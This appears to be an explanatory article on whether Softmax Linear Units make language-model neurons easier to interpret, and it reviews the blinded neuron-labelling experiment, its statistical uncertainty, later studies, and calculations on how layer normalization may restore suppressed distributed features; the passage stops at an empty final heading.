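To test whether SoLU makes neurons easier to understand, Elhage and colleagues had people look at individual neurons from their SoLU and GeLU models. Working out what one neuron does can take a long time; earlier researchers had devoted two papers, with seven kinds of evidence, to a handful of vision-model neurons that seemed to detect curves. The SoLU team wanted to compare hundreds of neurons from eleven models, so they asked the easier question of whether a person could quickly find a plausible explanation of when a neuron fires.

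### The blinded experiment

The procedure for each neuron had four steps:

1. The researchers picked a neuron at random from one of the models and collected about 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, on which it fired most strongly. For SoLU models, they used the activations before the extra layer normalization.
2. They highlighted the tokens on which the neuron fired, in shades of red that showed how strongly.
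3. An evaluator who did not know which model the neuron came from skimmed the snippets for 1–2 minutes, looking for a common theme.
4. The evaluator marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

Three of the paper's authors judged 60 SoLU neurons and 60 baseline neurons at each of five model sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers). The SoLU models differ from the baseline in both their activation function and their extra layer normalization. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU, and the evaluators judged 60 of its neurons. The total was 660 neurons, which would take 11 to 22 hours to judge if only one person judged each neuron.

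### Results and their uncertainty

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators found about 35% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%. The 16-layer model with only the normalization scored about halfway between its SoLU and baseline counterparts.

With 60 neurons per model, chance can shift these percentages noticeably. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of interpretable neurons in two samples of n neurons each, the standard error of the difference between them is

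√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

With 60 neurons in each group, the standard error of the difference between 35% and 60% is 8.8 percentage points. The figures below are new calculations from the reported percentages, and are approximate because those percentages are.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU and baseline, any one size up to 40 layers | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
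| SoLU and baseline, the four sizes up to 40 layers combined | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| SoLU and baseline, 64 layers | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Normalization only and baseline, 16 layers | 12.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

The gain in models with up to 40 layers is almost certainly not due to chance. It is nearly three standard errors at a single model size, and it appeared at four sizes.

The result at 64 layers is much less clear. The 95% confidence interval for the gain there is about −8 to 26 points, which includes both no gain and the 25 points of the smaller models. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters, but the drop in the gain, from 25 points to 9, is only 1.6 standard errors. There is better evidence that the share of interpretable SoLU neurons fell, from 60% to 42%, a drop of 2.5 standard errors.

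The researchers did not know why SoLU helped less in their largest model. They suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a person can't recognize in two minutes. The 64-layer model's neurons did seem more sophisticated to them. But harder concepts should also have made the baseline neurons harder to interpret, and the share of baseline neurons that were interpretable stayed at about a third. They also suggested that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect. Splitting the softmax across processors, as they did in their larger models, might also have contributed, although they found no substantial effect in informal experiments.

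For a 9-point gain to reach three standard errors, the evaluators would have needed to judge about 500 neurons from each 64-layer model, which would have taken 17 to 34 hours.

The normalization-only result is also hard to interpret. If the halfway figure is accurate, about half of the gain comes from layer normalization, which the researchers added to improve performance, and only the rest comes from competition between neurons. But the figure is about 1.4 standard errors from both the baseline and the SoLU model, so this sample can't rule out that normalization accounts for none or all of the gain.

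### How much depends on the evaluator

Two of the three evaluators found about 40% of baseline neurons interpretable, and the third found about 20%. All three found about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. They compared notes after the experiment and concluded that the third evaluator had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore weak firings.

The evaluators disagreed by 20 points about the baseline, which is almost as large as the average effect of SoLU. A figure such as "35% of ordinary neurons are interpretable" therefore means little by itself. The comparison between models is more reliable, because each evaluator applied the same standard to both kinds of model and all three found a gain, of about 20 points in two cases and 40 in the third.

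The third evaluator's attention to weak firings also suggests a possible bias. SoLU shrinks moderate activations much more than large ones, so its highlights should look cleaner even if a neuron's input weights are no more selective. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 8 on one kind of text and 6 on an unrelated kind. GeLU outputs 8 and 6, so the second response is three quarters as strong as the first and shows up clearly. In a SoLU layer where the other 2,047 neurons are at zero, the outputs are 4.74 and 0.99. The second response is then about a fifth as strong as the first, and an evaluator may dismiss it as faint.

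If later layers receive the weak activation at a fifth of the strength, the neuron has become more selective in its effects, but if the layer normalization enlarges it again, part of the improvement is only apparent. The contrast may also have weakened the blinding, since evaluators who had worked with SoLU models might have recognized the cleaner highlights. The reshaping can't explain any gain in the normalization-only model, which has no softmax, but that gain is uncertain.

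### What the neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models without blinding or a systematic comparison to the GeLU models. They report that they could not find most of these kinds of neurons before they had SoLU models. The difference seemed greatest in early layers.

The best-supported example comes from the one-layer model. It is a neuron that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. In a one-layer model, an MLP neuron can influence only the final prediction, so researchers can calculate its effect from the weights. They multiply the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Leaving layer normalization aside, the effect is

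change in logits = activation × (W_U · w_out)

where w_out is the neuron's column of W_out and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits.

The calculation shows that the base64 neuron raises the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowers the scores of English fragments. This check is independent of the snippets because the text on which a neuron fires depends on its input weights, while its effect on the prediction depends on its output weights. Here both fit the same rule, that base64 text is likely to continue as base64. The researchers also found neurons in the same model for text in capitals and for a number followed by a comma, as in the first part of "4,200".

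The larger models had different kinds of neurons at different depths. Many early neurons assembled tokens into meaningful units. One fired on the "ing" of "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Others distinguished between uses of the same token. Three neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, one for each language, and none fired on the English word. Different neurons also responded to "<" in Python code, in web markup and in chat logs.

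Middle layers had more abstract neurons. One fired on a number, written in digits or words, only when it gave a count of people. Another seemed to help the model follow the columns of a table drawn with text characters. Some, such as neurons for famous people and geographic regions, resembled neurons that other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

Late neurons often turned a word back into tokens, the reverse of what early neurons did. To write "stragglers", the model has to produce "st", "rag" and "glers" one after another. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely. Another fired on "n" and made "app" more likely, as in "nappies".

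Some neurons seemed to split as models grew. A smaller model might have one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A neuron for tokens that are German in context but also occur in English could likewise split into neurons for individual words, such as "die". This complicates comparisons between model sizes.

These examples show that SoLU models contain neurons with recognizable and sometimes quite specific roles. They do not show how common such neurons are, and the researchers said they were not very confident in most of their individual interpretations.

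### What the strongest firings leave out

A neuron that detects a property should fire only when the property is present, and whenever it is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) calls the first requirement specificity and the second sensitivity. The SoLU experiment tested specificity only for the strongest firings and hardly tested sensitivity.

If a neuron's 20 snippets all had the word "apple" highlighted, the evaluator would call it an apple neuron, even though it might fire only on apples in recipes and ignore the other nine tenths of apples in the training data. The evaluators could notice this only if an unhighlighted "apple" appeared in one of the 20 snippets. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness when they published the results. They also expected evaluators to miss some interpretable neurons, since two minutes may be too short to recognize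 a simple but unfamiliar pattern.

Strong firings can also make a neuron appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found such neurons in an earlier language model. The sentences that most excited one neuron were about song lyrics in one dataset, historical events in Wikipedia, and, in a collection of books, people taking objects out of containers. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a convincing explanation, but a different one depending on the dataset.

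When a neuron responds to several features with different strengths, the strongest feature in the dataset can fill the list of top examples and hide the others. Taking examples from the broad mixture of text the model trained on reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's embedding space and partly to common text collections, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They found the same effect for linear combinations of activations, which need not align with any single neuron. A common theme among a neuron's top examples therefore does not show that a feature is aligned with that neuron.

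The SoLU evaluators judged only individual neurons. They could also have judged top snippets for random directions in the same MLP layers. If about 60% of those directions had also seemed interpretable, the experiment would have shown that SoLU makes activations in general easier to label, but not that it aligns features with neurons. A much lower share would have directly supported the designers' explanation.

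Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure. In a note added after publication, they say they had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them more pessimistic, at least about models designed to make strong activations monosemantic. They now consider the measure, which they had used to evaluate an architectural change, "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments".

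In ordinary models, neurons with a clear theme at their highest activations might also tend to be cleaner at lower ones. But an activation function that favors the strongest neurons in a layer can make the highest activations cleaner without improving the rest. The measure would then be unreliable for the very models it was meant to assess. *Softmax Linear Units* examines one SoLU neuron, which responds to "left" and "right", across its whole range, but this is a single informal case.

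### Scoring the whole range

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, designed their evaluation partly to correct this weakness in the company's earlier work. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared these features with the model's neurons.

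The examples came from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation, not just from the strongest activations. A blinded annotator, again one of the authors, formed a hypothesis about each feature or neuron and scored intervals separately against it. The score reflected how confident and specific the explanation was, how well the activations fitted it, and whether the effect on the output made sense. This took far more work per neuron, so the annotator scored only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

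The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The median for feature intervals was 12, and intervals scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median of 0 is consistent with the 35% from the SoLU experiment, because if 65% of ordinary neurons have no apparent theme, the median neuron has none either. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because the two models differed in activation function and training data.

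Even a good feature can be much less specific at low activations than at high ones. One feature that Bricken and colleagues extracted responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounted for 98% of the tokens that activated the feature above 5 but only 25% of those that barely activated it, so someone who looked only at the top examples would have thought it was a nearly perfect Arabic detector.

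The SoLU work had found a neuron for base64. Towards Monosemanticity found a base64 feature in a ReLU model that had no comparable neuron. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature, at only 0.18, responded to base64 but also to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. This fits the idea that SoLU gives some features their own neuron when an ordinary model would spread them across several. But this is one example, the two models were trained on different data, and the SoLU neuron has not been examined across its full range of activity, as the feature was.

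No published study appears to have applied such scoring to a representative sample of SoLU neurons. Until one does, the safest reading of the 35% and 60% figures is that SoLU gives more neurons a clear theme at their strongest activations.

### Other uses of SoLU models

Anthropic's SoLU models are not public, so outside researchers have mostly used Nanda's. Nanda worked on the SoLU paper at Anthropic, then trained a range of small SoLU models, some with GeLU counterparts. He uploaded one of them, *SoLU_1L128W_C4_Width_Scan*, on November 1, 2022, four months after the paper came out. The one-layer *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code* had about 23,000 downloads in one month of 2026, although many may have been automated. Nanda also built Neuroscope, a website that shows the 20 text snippets that most strongly activate each neuron in these models.

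The 2023 stitching study compared the residual streams of these SoLU and GeLU models but did not count interpretable neurons. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) is the most extensive study of the neurons, and it replaced the human evaluator with a program. The researchers chose a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons per layer because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret.

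For each neuron, the program took ten of the top 20 snippets and cut each down to the shortest passage that still produced at least half of the original activation. It then replaced tokens one at a time to see which ones the neuron depended on, and tried likely substitutes for the important ones. From the results it built a graph of the tokens that make the neuron fire and the context they need. One graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" after certain words, such as "everyone".

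The graph can predict where the neuron will fire in new text, so the researchers tested it on the other ten snippets. Precision is the share of predicted firings that occurred, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. For comparison, the last column gives the F1 score of a table that records which tokens the neuron had fired on before and ignores their context.

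| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the token table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Fifth | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs describe early neurons fairly well and late ones poorly. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues saw in their models, where early neurons often depended on a few specific tokens and later ones on broader ideas. A method that matches exact tokens will do badly on a neuron for numbers of people, even if the neuron has a single clear meaning. Low scores in later layers therefore don't show that those neurons are polysemantic.

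The precision column helps show how often a neuron fails to fire when its supposed pattern is present, which the human evaluators could barely assess. In the last layer, the neuron did not fire in 62% of the places where its graph predicted it would. Either the neurons are more selective than their top examples suggest or the graphs leave out necessary context, and the scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

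Foote and colleagues still tested only the top of each neuron's activation range. Both halves of the data came from the 20 strongest snippets, and an activation had to exceed half of the neuron's maximum to count as firing. Even so, some neurons had several unrelated meanings. One neuron's graph had three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase, and variations on the English "a fun, over the top".

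Foote and colleagues also searched for neurons that have the same function. They found 60 pairs whose graphs shared more than 90% of both their firing tokens and their context tokens, including two neurons in different layers with identical graphs. These pairs involve at most 120 of the model's 18,432 neurons, or less than 1%. They suggest that the model may spread features over several neurons because of superposition, or may keep spare copies of important features.

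*Neuron to Graph* did not run the same analysis on a GeLU model, so it can't show whether SoLU neurons are easier to describe.

### No known replication

Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published a replication of the increase from 35% to 60%. Nanda proposed one as a project for newcomers, using his small SoLU and GeLU models, and also suggested looking for a more robust measure. Both kinds of model are freely available, and some pairs had the same initial weights and the same order of training data. One person could judge sixty neurons from each model in such a pair in two to four hours.

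In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues write that SoLU's competition makes monosemantic neurons more common, citing only the 2022 paper for SoLU. This claim is stronger than the evidence. The experiment in that paper counted neurons whose strongest activations had a common theme, and its designers no longer consider this a reliable sign that a neuron has one meaning.

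## How layer normalization restores suppressed activations

Evaluators judged SoLU neurons by their activations before the extra layer normalization, but W_out receives the activations after it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that distributed features pass through SoLU as small activations that the normalization then makes large again, an effect they call smuggling.

### The softmax denominator cancels

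Write Z for the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all the neurons in the layer. Z is the same for every neuron at a given token, so dividing by it only changes the overall scale of the vector. Layer normalization ignores that scale, which gives the identity that Elhage and colleagues derive:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

In a layer of four neurons with pre-activations (4, 1, 0, 0), the softmax denominator Z is 59.3, and SoLU gives (3.68, 0.05, 0, 0). Without the division by Z, the result is (218.4, 2.7, 0, 0). Layer normalization turns both vectors into (1.73, −0.56, −0.59, −0.59), before its learned scale and shift.

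Apart from a small correction discussed below, replacing the softmax with the elementwise function x · exp(x) would therefore leave the network's predictions unchanged, with the same weights. That function is still superlinear, and neurons still compete, because a strong neuron raises the standard deviation by which the normalization divides all the others. The competition that affects later layers thus comes from the normalization, and the softmax changes only the values a researcher sees before normalization.

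Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with the exponential function and switch to SoLU afterwards, which would avoid the small amount of computation the softmax needs, but they caution about numerical precision. A pre-activation of 10 gives x · exp(x) ≈ 220,000, which exceeds 65,504, the largest number that the common 16-bit floating-point format can hold. Softmax code usually avoids such overflows by subtracting the largest pre-activation before exponentiating.

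### How a distributed feature regains its length

Suppose that k of a layer's n neurons have the same positive output v after SoLU and the rest are at zero. Ignoring ε and the learned scale and shift, layer normalization works as follows:

mean: μ = kv / n

standard deviation: σ = v · √(k(n − k)) / n

each active neuron: (v − μ) / σ = √((n − k) / k)

each idle neuron: (0 − μ) / σ = −√(k / (n − k))

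The value v has dropped out. However small SoLU made the active neurons, they end up with the same output, which depends only on how many of them there are. The squared length of the vector is

k · (n − k)/k + (n − k) · k/(n − k) = n

so its length is always √n.

We can see what this does to a distributed feature by comparing two features in a layer of 2,048 neurons, the width of Nanda's small SoLU models. Feature A puts a pre-activation of 10 on one neuron. Feature B puts 1.25 on each of 64 other neurons, so it has the same length (1.25 · √64 = 10). All remaining neurons are at zero. The figures in this and the following examples are new calculations from the formulas, not measurements.

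| | Feature A alone | Feature B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length before SoLU | 10 | 10 |
| Each active neuron after SoLU | 9.15 | 0.0020 |
| Length after SoLU | 9.15 | 0.0158 |
| Each active neuron after layer normalization | 45.2 | 5.57 |
| Length after layer normalization | 45.3 | 45.3 |

SoLU makes B about 580 times shorter than A. Layer normalization then enlarges A about 5 times and B about 2,900 times, so the two are equally long again. B's activations are therefore very small if inspected between the two operations, but W_out receives a vector as long as the one for A.

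### Two tiers of features

When both features are present, however, SoLU gives A's neuron an output of 9.09 and each of B's neurons 0.00018, a ratio of about 50,500 to 1. The ratio of the pre-activations was only 8 to 1, and the exponential multiplies it by exp(10 − 1.25) ≈ 6,300. Layer normalization can't undo this because it divides every neuron by the same number. It sets A's neuron to 45.2, B's neurons to −0.0212 and the idle neurons to −0.0221. The only remaining sign of B is the gap of 0.0009 between its neurons and the idle ones, compared with 5.75 when B was alone.

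Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU with layer normalization creates something like two tiers of features. Neuron-aligned features dominate the layer whenever any are present. Distributed features have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned features are present, because the normalization scales them back up only in that case.

The boundary between the tiers is gradual. In the table below, B stays at full strength while the pre-activation of A's neuron varies. Each entry is the gap between B's neurons and the idle neurons after layer normalization, which measures how much of B reaches W_out. The middle column shows the results with GeLU in place of SoLU and the normalization kept.

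| Pre-activation of A's neuron | Gap for B, GeLU and normalization | Gap for B, SoLU and normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 5.62 | 5.29 |
| 4 | 5.24 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4.26 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 0.0009 |

With SoLU, most of the change happens between 2 and 6, well below the 7.6 at which a neuron takes half the softmax weight in a layer this wide. A neuron at 4 already cuts B's effect to less than a sixth. Both features look weak before the normalization, but their ratio is 50 to 1, and the normalization preserves that ratio.

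The GeLU column shows that layer normalization makes neurons compete mildly even without SoLU. A commenter on the post *Re-Examining LayerNorm* similarly compared the operation to lateral inhibition, because extreme values of one neuron affect the others. This mild competition might help explain why the 16-layer model with only the extra normalization seemed to have somewhat more interpretable neurons than its baseline, if that difference was real.

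The example overstates how much layer normalization restores B, because real layers always contain other activity. Suppose the pre-activations have random background values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B adds 1.25 to its 64 neurons. After normalization, B raises those neurons by about 1.4 on average, compared with 5.75 in an otherwise silent layer. The increase is smaller because layer normalization fixes the length of the whole vector, and the background takes up part of that length. The same background has little effect on a feature that adds 10 to a single neuron.

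### Groups of neurons

In the larger, blocked SoLU models, Z differs between groups of neurons but still cancels because each group has its own normalization. If Elhage and colleagues had split only the softmax, the different denominators would have changed the relative sizes of the groups, and the identity would not have held.

Splitting also confines a neuron-aligned feature's dominance to its own group. Suppose the 2,048 neurons are divided into eight groups of 256, each containing eight of B's neurons, and A's neuron is at 10 in one of the groups. B nearly disappears in that group. In the other seven, the normalization gives B's neurons √(248/8) = 5.57, the same value they had when A was absent. So 56 of B's 64 neurons keep their full effect while A is strongly active.

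If trained models use this route, distributed features in the larger SoLU models can get through even when some neurons in the layer are strongly active. This would also weaken the incentive to give each feature its own neuron. The informal tests of splitting could easily have missed these features because Elhage and colleagues looked at activations before the normalization.

### When the normalization removes a feature

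Layer normalization does not restore every distributed vector. SoLU turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The mean of that vector is 0.25, so subtracting it leaves all zeros, and rescaling cannot restore the feature. The layer then outputs only its learned constants.

This happens because layer normalization subtracts the mean. RMSNorm, which *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes as a simpler variant that the language model Gopher used, skips that step. It would turn the four values of 0.25 back into (1, 1, 1, 1).

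Subtracting the mean removes little of B. It removes only the component that is equal on all neurons, which accounts for k/n of the squared length when k of the layer's n neurons are equally active. That fraction is 64/2,048, or about 3%, for B, and 50% for a feature that excites half the layer equally.

A feature can also spread over the entire layer and survive, as long as it raises some neurons and lowers others. If half of the 2,048 neurons are at 0.221 and half are at −0.221, the vector again has a length of 10. SoLU shrinks it to a length of 0.005 and makes the positive outputs about 1.6 times as large as the negative ones. Ideal layer normalization subtracts the mean, which removes that asymmetry, and then rescales the two halves to 1 and −1. This restores the original pattern exactly, with a length of 45.3. The uniform vector is therefore a special case, and a network that learns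 its own input weights can easily avoid it.

The pattern survives well here partly because the pre-activations take only two values. SoLU distorts a distributed feature with uneven strengths, and layer normalization does not repair this. If one neuron's pre-activation is 1 and another's is 2, the second neuron's output is 2 · exp(1) ≈ 5.4 times the first's. The distortion shrinks as the pre-activations get closer, since it depends on the exponential of their difference. Thinly spread features therefore keep their pattern better than moderately concentrated ones, although SoLU shrinks them more.

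### The limit set by epsilon

The constant ε imposes a more general limit, because with it the softmax denominator no longer cancels completely. Writing uᵢ for xᵢ · exp(xᵢ), with mean ū and variance σᵤ², the output before the learned scale and shift is

LN(SoLU(x))ᵢ = (uᵢ − ū) / √(σᵤ² + ε · Z²)

If ε were zero, layer normalization would cancel the softmax denominator Z. Otherwise, Z affects the output whenever ε · Z² is comparable to the variance σᵤ², which happens when no neuron's activation is much larger than the rest.

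A realistic value for ε is 10⁻⁵, the default in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026). TransformerLens is a software library that Nanda created for examining the activations of language models, and it offers SoLU followed by layer normalization as an option. The normalization code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026) adds ε to the variance before taking the square root, as in the formula above. The code can therefore enlarge a vector by a factor of at most 1/√ε, about 316, before applying the learned scale.

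Feature B's activations would have to be multiplied by 2,900 to be fully normalized. Their variance after SoLU is about 0.00000012, far below ε, so layer normalization multiplies them by only 314. B's neurons end up at 0.60 instead of 5.57, and the whole vector has a length of 4.9 instead of 45.3. ε has practically no effect on A, whose variance is 0.04. SoLU had left B 580 times shorter than A, and normalization with a realistic ε undoes most of this, leaving B about nine times shorter.

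The loss is greater when a pattern is spread more thinly, and the pattern that covers all 2,048 neurons loses a factor of 29. Narrower groups reduce the loss because Z is smaller. In the layer split into groups of 256, B loses only a factor of 1.5 in the groups without A. The loss also depends on ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, B in the undivided layer would lose a factor of 3. The value of ε in Anthropic's own models may differ.

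Learned weights could compensate in two ways:

- The normalization's learned scale, or W_out, could multiply B's neurons by nine. These amount to the same thing, because one can fold the scale into the linear map that follows, as TransformerLens' documentation page *Further Comments* explains. But this would also enlarge any neuron-aligned feature that uses the same neurons.
- W_in could make B's pre-activations larger. Doubling them from 1.25 to 2.5 reduces the loss from a factor of nine to a factor of 1.9, because the exponential makes the output grow much faster than the input.

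The second way is easy, so ε probably does not prevent smuggling in a trained network, though it does make very faint patterns not worth using. ε also limits how much the normalization amplifies noise at a token where the layer has detected nothing. Without ε, the normalization would scale any activity to a length of √n. For example, random pre-activations with a standard deviation of 0.01 would come out with a length of 45, compared with about 0.07 when ε is 10⁻⁵.

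A very large ε switches the restoration off. The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* sets ε to 10¹², which is so much larger than the variance of any realistic activation that the normalization becomes division by a constant. Doing the same to the normalization after SoLU would leave B as faint as SoLU made it. The model's predictions would probably get worse for other reasons too, since it would have been trained with the normalization, unless researchers fine-tuned it afterwards.

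### Reading a neuron before or after normalization

Which texts activate a neuron most strongly can depend on whether a researcher reads its activation before or after layer normalization, because layer normalization divides by a different number at every token. For example, one neuron might be active on three texts. On the first, it and nine other neurons are at 8. On the second, it is the only active neuron, at 4. On the third, it and the other 63 neurons of feature B are at 1.25. All other neurons are at zero on each text, and ε is 10⁻⁵.

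| Text | Pre-activation | After SoLU | After layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons at 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 14.2 |
| One neuron at 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 26.6 |
| Sixty-four neurons at 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.002 | 0.60 |

Before layer normalization, the neuron's activation on the first text is seven times its activation on the second. After normalization, its activation on the second text is almost twice that on the first. If the two texts have nothing in common, a researcher could label the same neuron differently depending on whether the values were taken before or after normalization.

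Before the normalization, the third text's activation is less than 0.3% of the strongest, which is too weak to notice. Afterwards it is about 2%, and it would be 12% if ε were negligible. A researcher who examines only the strongest activations would miss the text both before and after the normalization, but one who examines the whole range would be much more likely to find it afterwards.

The equivalent network with the exponential function shows how arbitrary the values before normalization are. In that network, they would be 23,848 for the first text, 218 for the second and 4.4 for the third. The first value would be 109 times the second instead of seven times, even though the two networks make identical predictions when ε is negligible.

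Part of the clarity measured in SoLU neurons may therefore depend on where the evaluators looked. This is an inference from the formulas, and the size of the effect depends on how often trained networks produce such patterns. The comparison with GeLU was also uneven, because the evaluators saw the activations that W_out receives in the baseline models but the activations one step earlier in the SoLU models. The 60% figure thus describes neurons at the point where distributed features are faintest.

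The values after SoLU are useful for finding neuron-aligned features because SoLU suppresses everything else. The values after normalization are the right ones for studying a neuron's effect on the rest of the network, because W_out multiplies them.

The distinction is easy to miss. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* lists three reading points inside an MLP layer, named "pre", "mid" and "post", and uses "mid", the point between the activation function and normalization, only for SoLU models. "Post" therefore refers to the output of GeLU in an ordinary model and to the normalized output in a SoLU model. Code that reads "post" in both models gets the values that W_out receives, but Elhage and colleagues did not base their count on those values. They did compare "mid" and "post" in some trained SoLU neurons and found a clear difference.

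## Evidence that features hide in small activations

The SoLU paper's only direct evidence of smuggling comes from comparing neurons' activations before and after layer normalization. For a variety of neurons that had seemed interpretable, Elhage and colleagues collected text snippets from across the whole range of each set of activations. After normalization, many more of the snippets were unrelated to the feature the neuron seemed to detect, especially where the activation was weak.

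One author then tried to check this impression more objectively on a single neuron, which responds to "left" and "right", especially where they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand snippets, some from before normalization and some from after, by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were unrelated to it much more often after normalization than before. Elhage and colleagues say the exercise was informal and unblinded and may be biased, but that the effect was "so striking that we believe it to be real".

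### Amplified noise would look similar

The effect probably is real, because the formulas predict it. But they predict it whether or not the weak activations carry anything useful.

Suppose a layer of 2,048 neurons has detected no features, and its pre-activations are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 47 of the pre-activations will exceed 2 by chance. The table compares a neuron at exactly 2 in this layer with the same neuron at 8 on a text that contains its feature. The other neurons' pre-activations are the same random values in both cases. These are new calculations, with ε set to 10⁻⁵.

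| | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present, pre-activation 8 | 3.75 | 45.2 |
| Chance fluctuation, pre-activation 2 | 0.004 | 1.1 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 0.1% | 2.4% |

Normalization makes the chance fluctuation about 20 times larger relative to the real response. Someone sorting snippets would find unrelated text among the weak activations after normalization, even though this layer has no hidden features.

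Smuggling also requires later computations to use the small activations. The left/right experiment did not measure effects on the model's predictions, so its results could reflect either hidden features or amplified noise. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless suspect that SoLU models contain many distributed features that are essential to performance and perhaps harder to study than in an ordinary model. They also warn that a researcher who looked only at the activations before normalization could miss these features and believe she had understood everything.

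Later work has repeated this account without adding evidence for it. Barez and colleagues, again citing only the 2022 paper, say that SoLU reveals the amplification. They think this suggests that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition, so they argue for constraining the whole network instead.

### The tests Nanda proposed

In early 2023, Nanda included the smuggling hypothesis in a list of open problems for newcomers to the field. He suggested looking for evidence in his one-layer SoLU model, where the MLP layer acts directly on the final prediction, and proposed three places to start:

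- how much the scale factor of the layer normalization varies between tokens and inputs
- tokens where a neuron has a low activation before normalization but a large direct effect on the logits
- tokens where the MLP layer as a whole has a large direct effect on the logits, but no single neuron does

Normalization multiplies the vector by a scale factor, 1/σ. If this factor were nearly the same at every token, normalization could not selectively enlarge distributed features. Smuggling therefore requires the factor to vary, but variation alone doesn't prove smuggling, because noise in a layer with small activations would also produce a high factor.

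Nanda also asked whether the distribution of the scale factor, or of the softmax denominator, has two peaks. In the earlier example with features A and B, normalization multiplied the vector by about 5 when the neuron-aligned feature was present and by 314 when the distributed feature was present alone. A trained layer that switches between two states like these should show a peak for each. A single smooth peak would suggest a more gradual mixture, but it wouldn't rule out smuggling, because neuron-aligned features of many strengths could fill the gap between the peaks.

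The second test suits a feature carried by a few weak neurons. If 64 neurons share a feature equally, each contributes only a sixty-fourth of its effect, so none stands out. The third test is meant for this case, but it would give the same result if several neuron-aligned features each had a modest effect on the same prediction.

### A hackathon study with a null result

Bagiński and colleagues tried all three tests at a hackathon later in 2023. They used Nanda's one-layer SoLU model and prompts written by ChatGPT, and warned that they had not checked their results carefully. They called the hypothesis "smearing".

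The researchers first tracked the scale factor as prompts got longer. It grew roughly logarithmically with the number of tokens in ordinary sentences and in prompts that repeated the word "ice". With random words, it peaked at about 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25, a difference they could not explain. The experiment shows that the factor varies, but if smuggling occurs, the factor should depend on which features are present, and prompt length is a poor proxy for that. They did not report how the factor was distributed over tokens, so Nanda's question about two peaks remains open.

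The researchers then looked for weak neurons with a large effect. At each position in a prompt, they took the 10% of activations with the smallest values before normalization. They ablated the corresponding values after normalization, removing them from the computation, and recorded how much the loss changed. Weak neurons with a large effect should have formed a separate cluster on a plot of activation against change in loss. No such cluster appeared, either for the lowest 10% or when they repeated the experiment with all activations.

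The researchers also tested whether normalization enlarges activations more at positions that matter but have no dominant neuron. They scored each position by multiplying the increase in loss from ablating it by 1 / (largest activation − mean activation), which is high when no neuron stands out. They found no difference between high-scoring and random positions in the ratio of mean activation after normalization to mean activation before it.

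For the third test, they plotted how the MLP layer's direct effect on the logits was distributed over different tokens. They reported no clear example of a token whose logit was substantially affected by the layer but not by any single neuron.

Bagiński and colleagues "failed to find compelling evidence" of smearing and considered the question unresolved. They also wondered whether they had missed evidence of smuggling in their ablations.

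### Why the null result is weak

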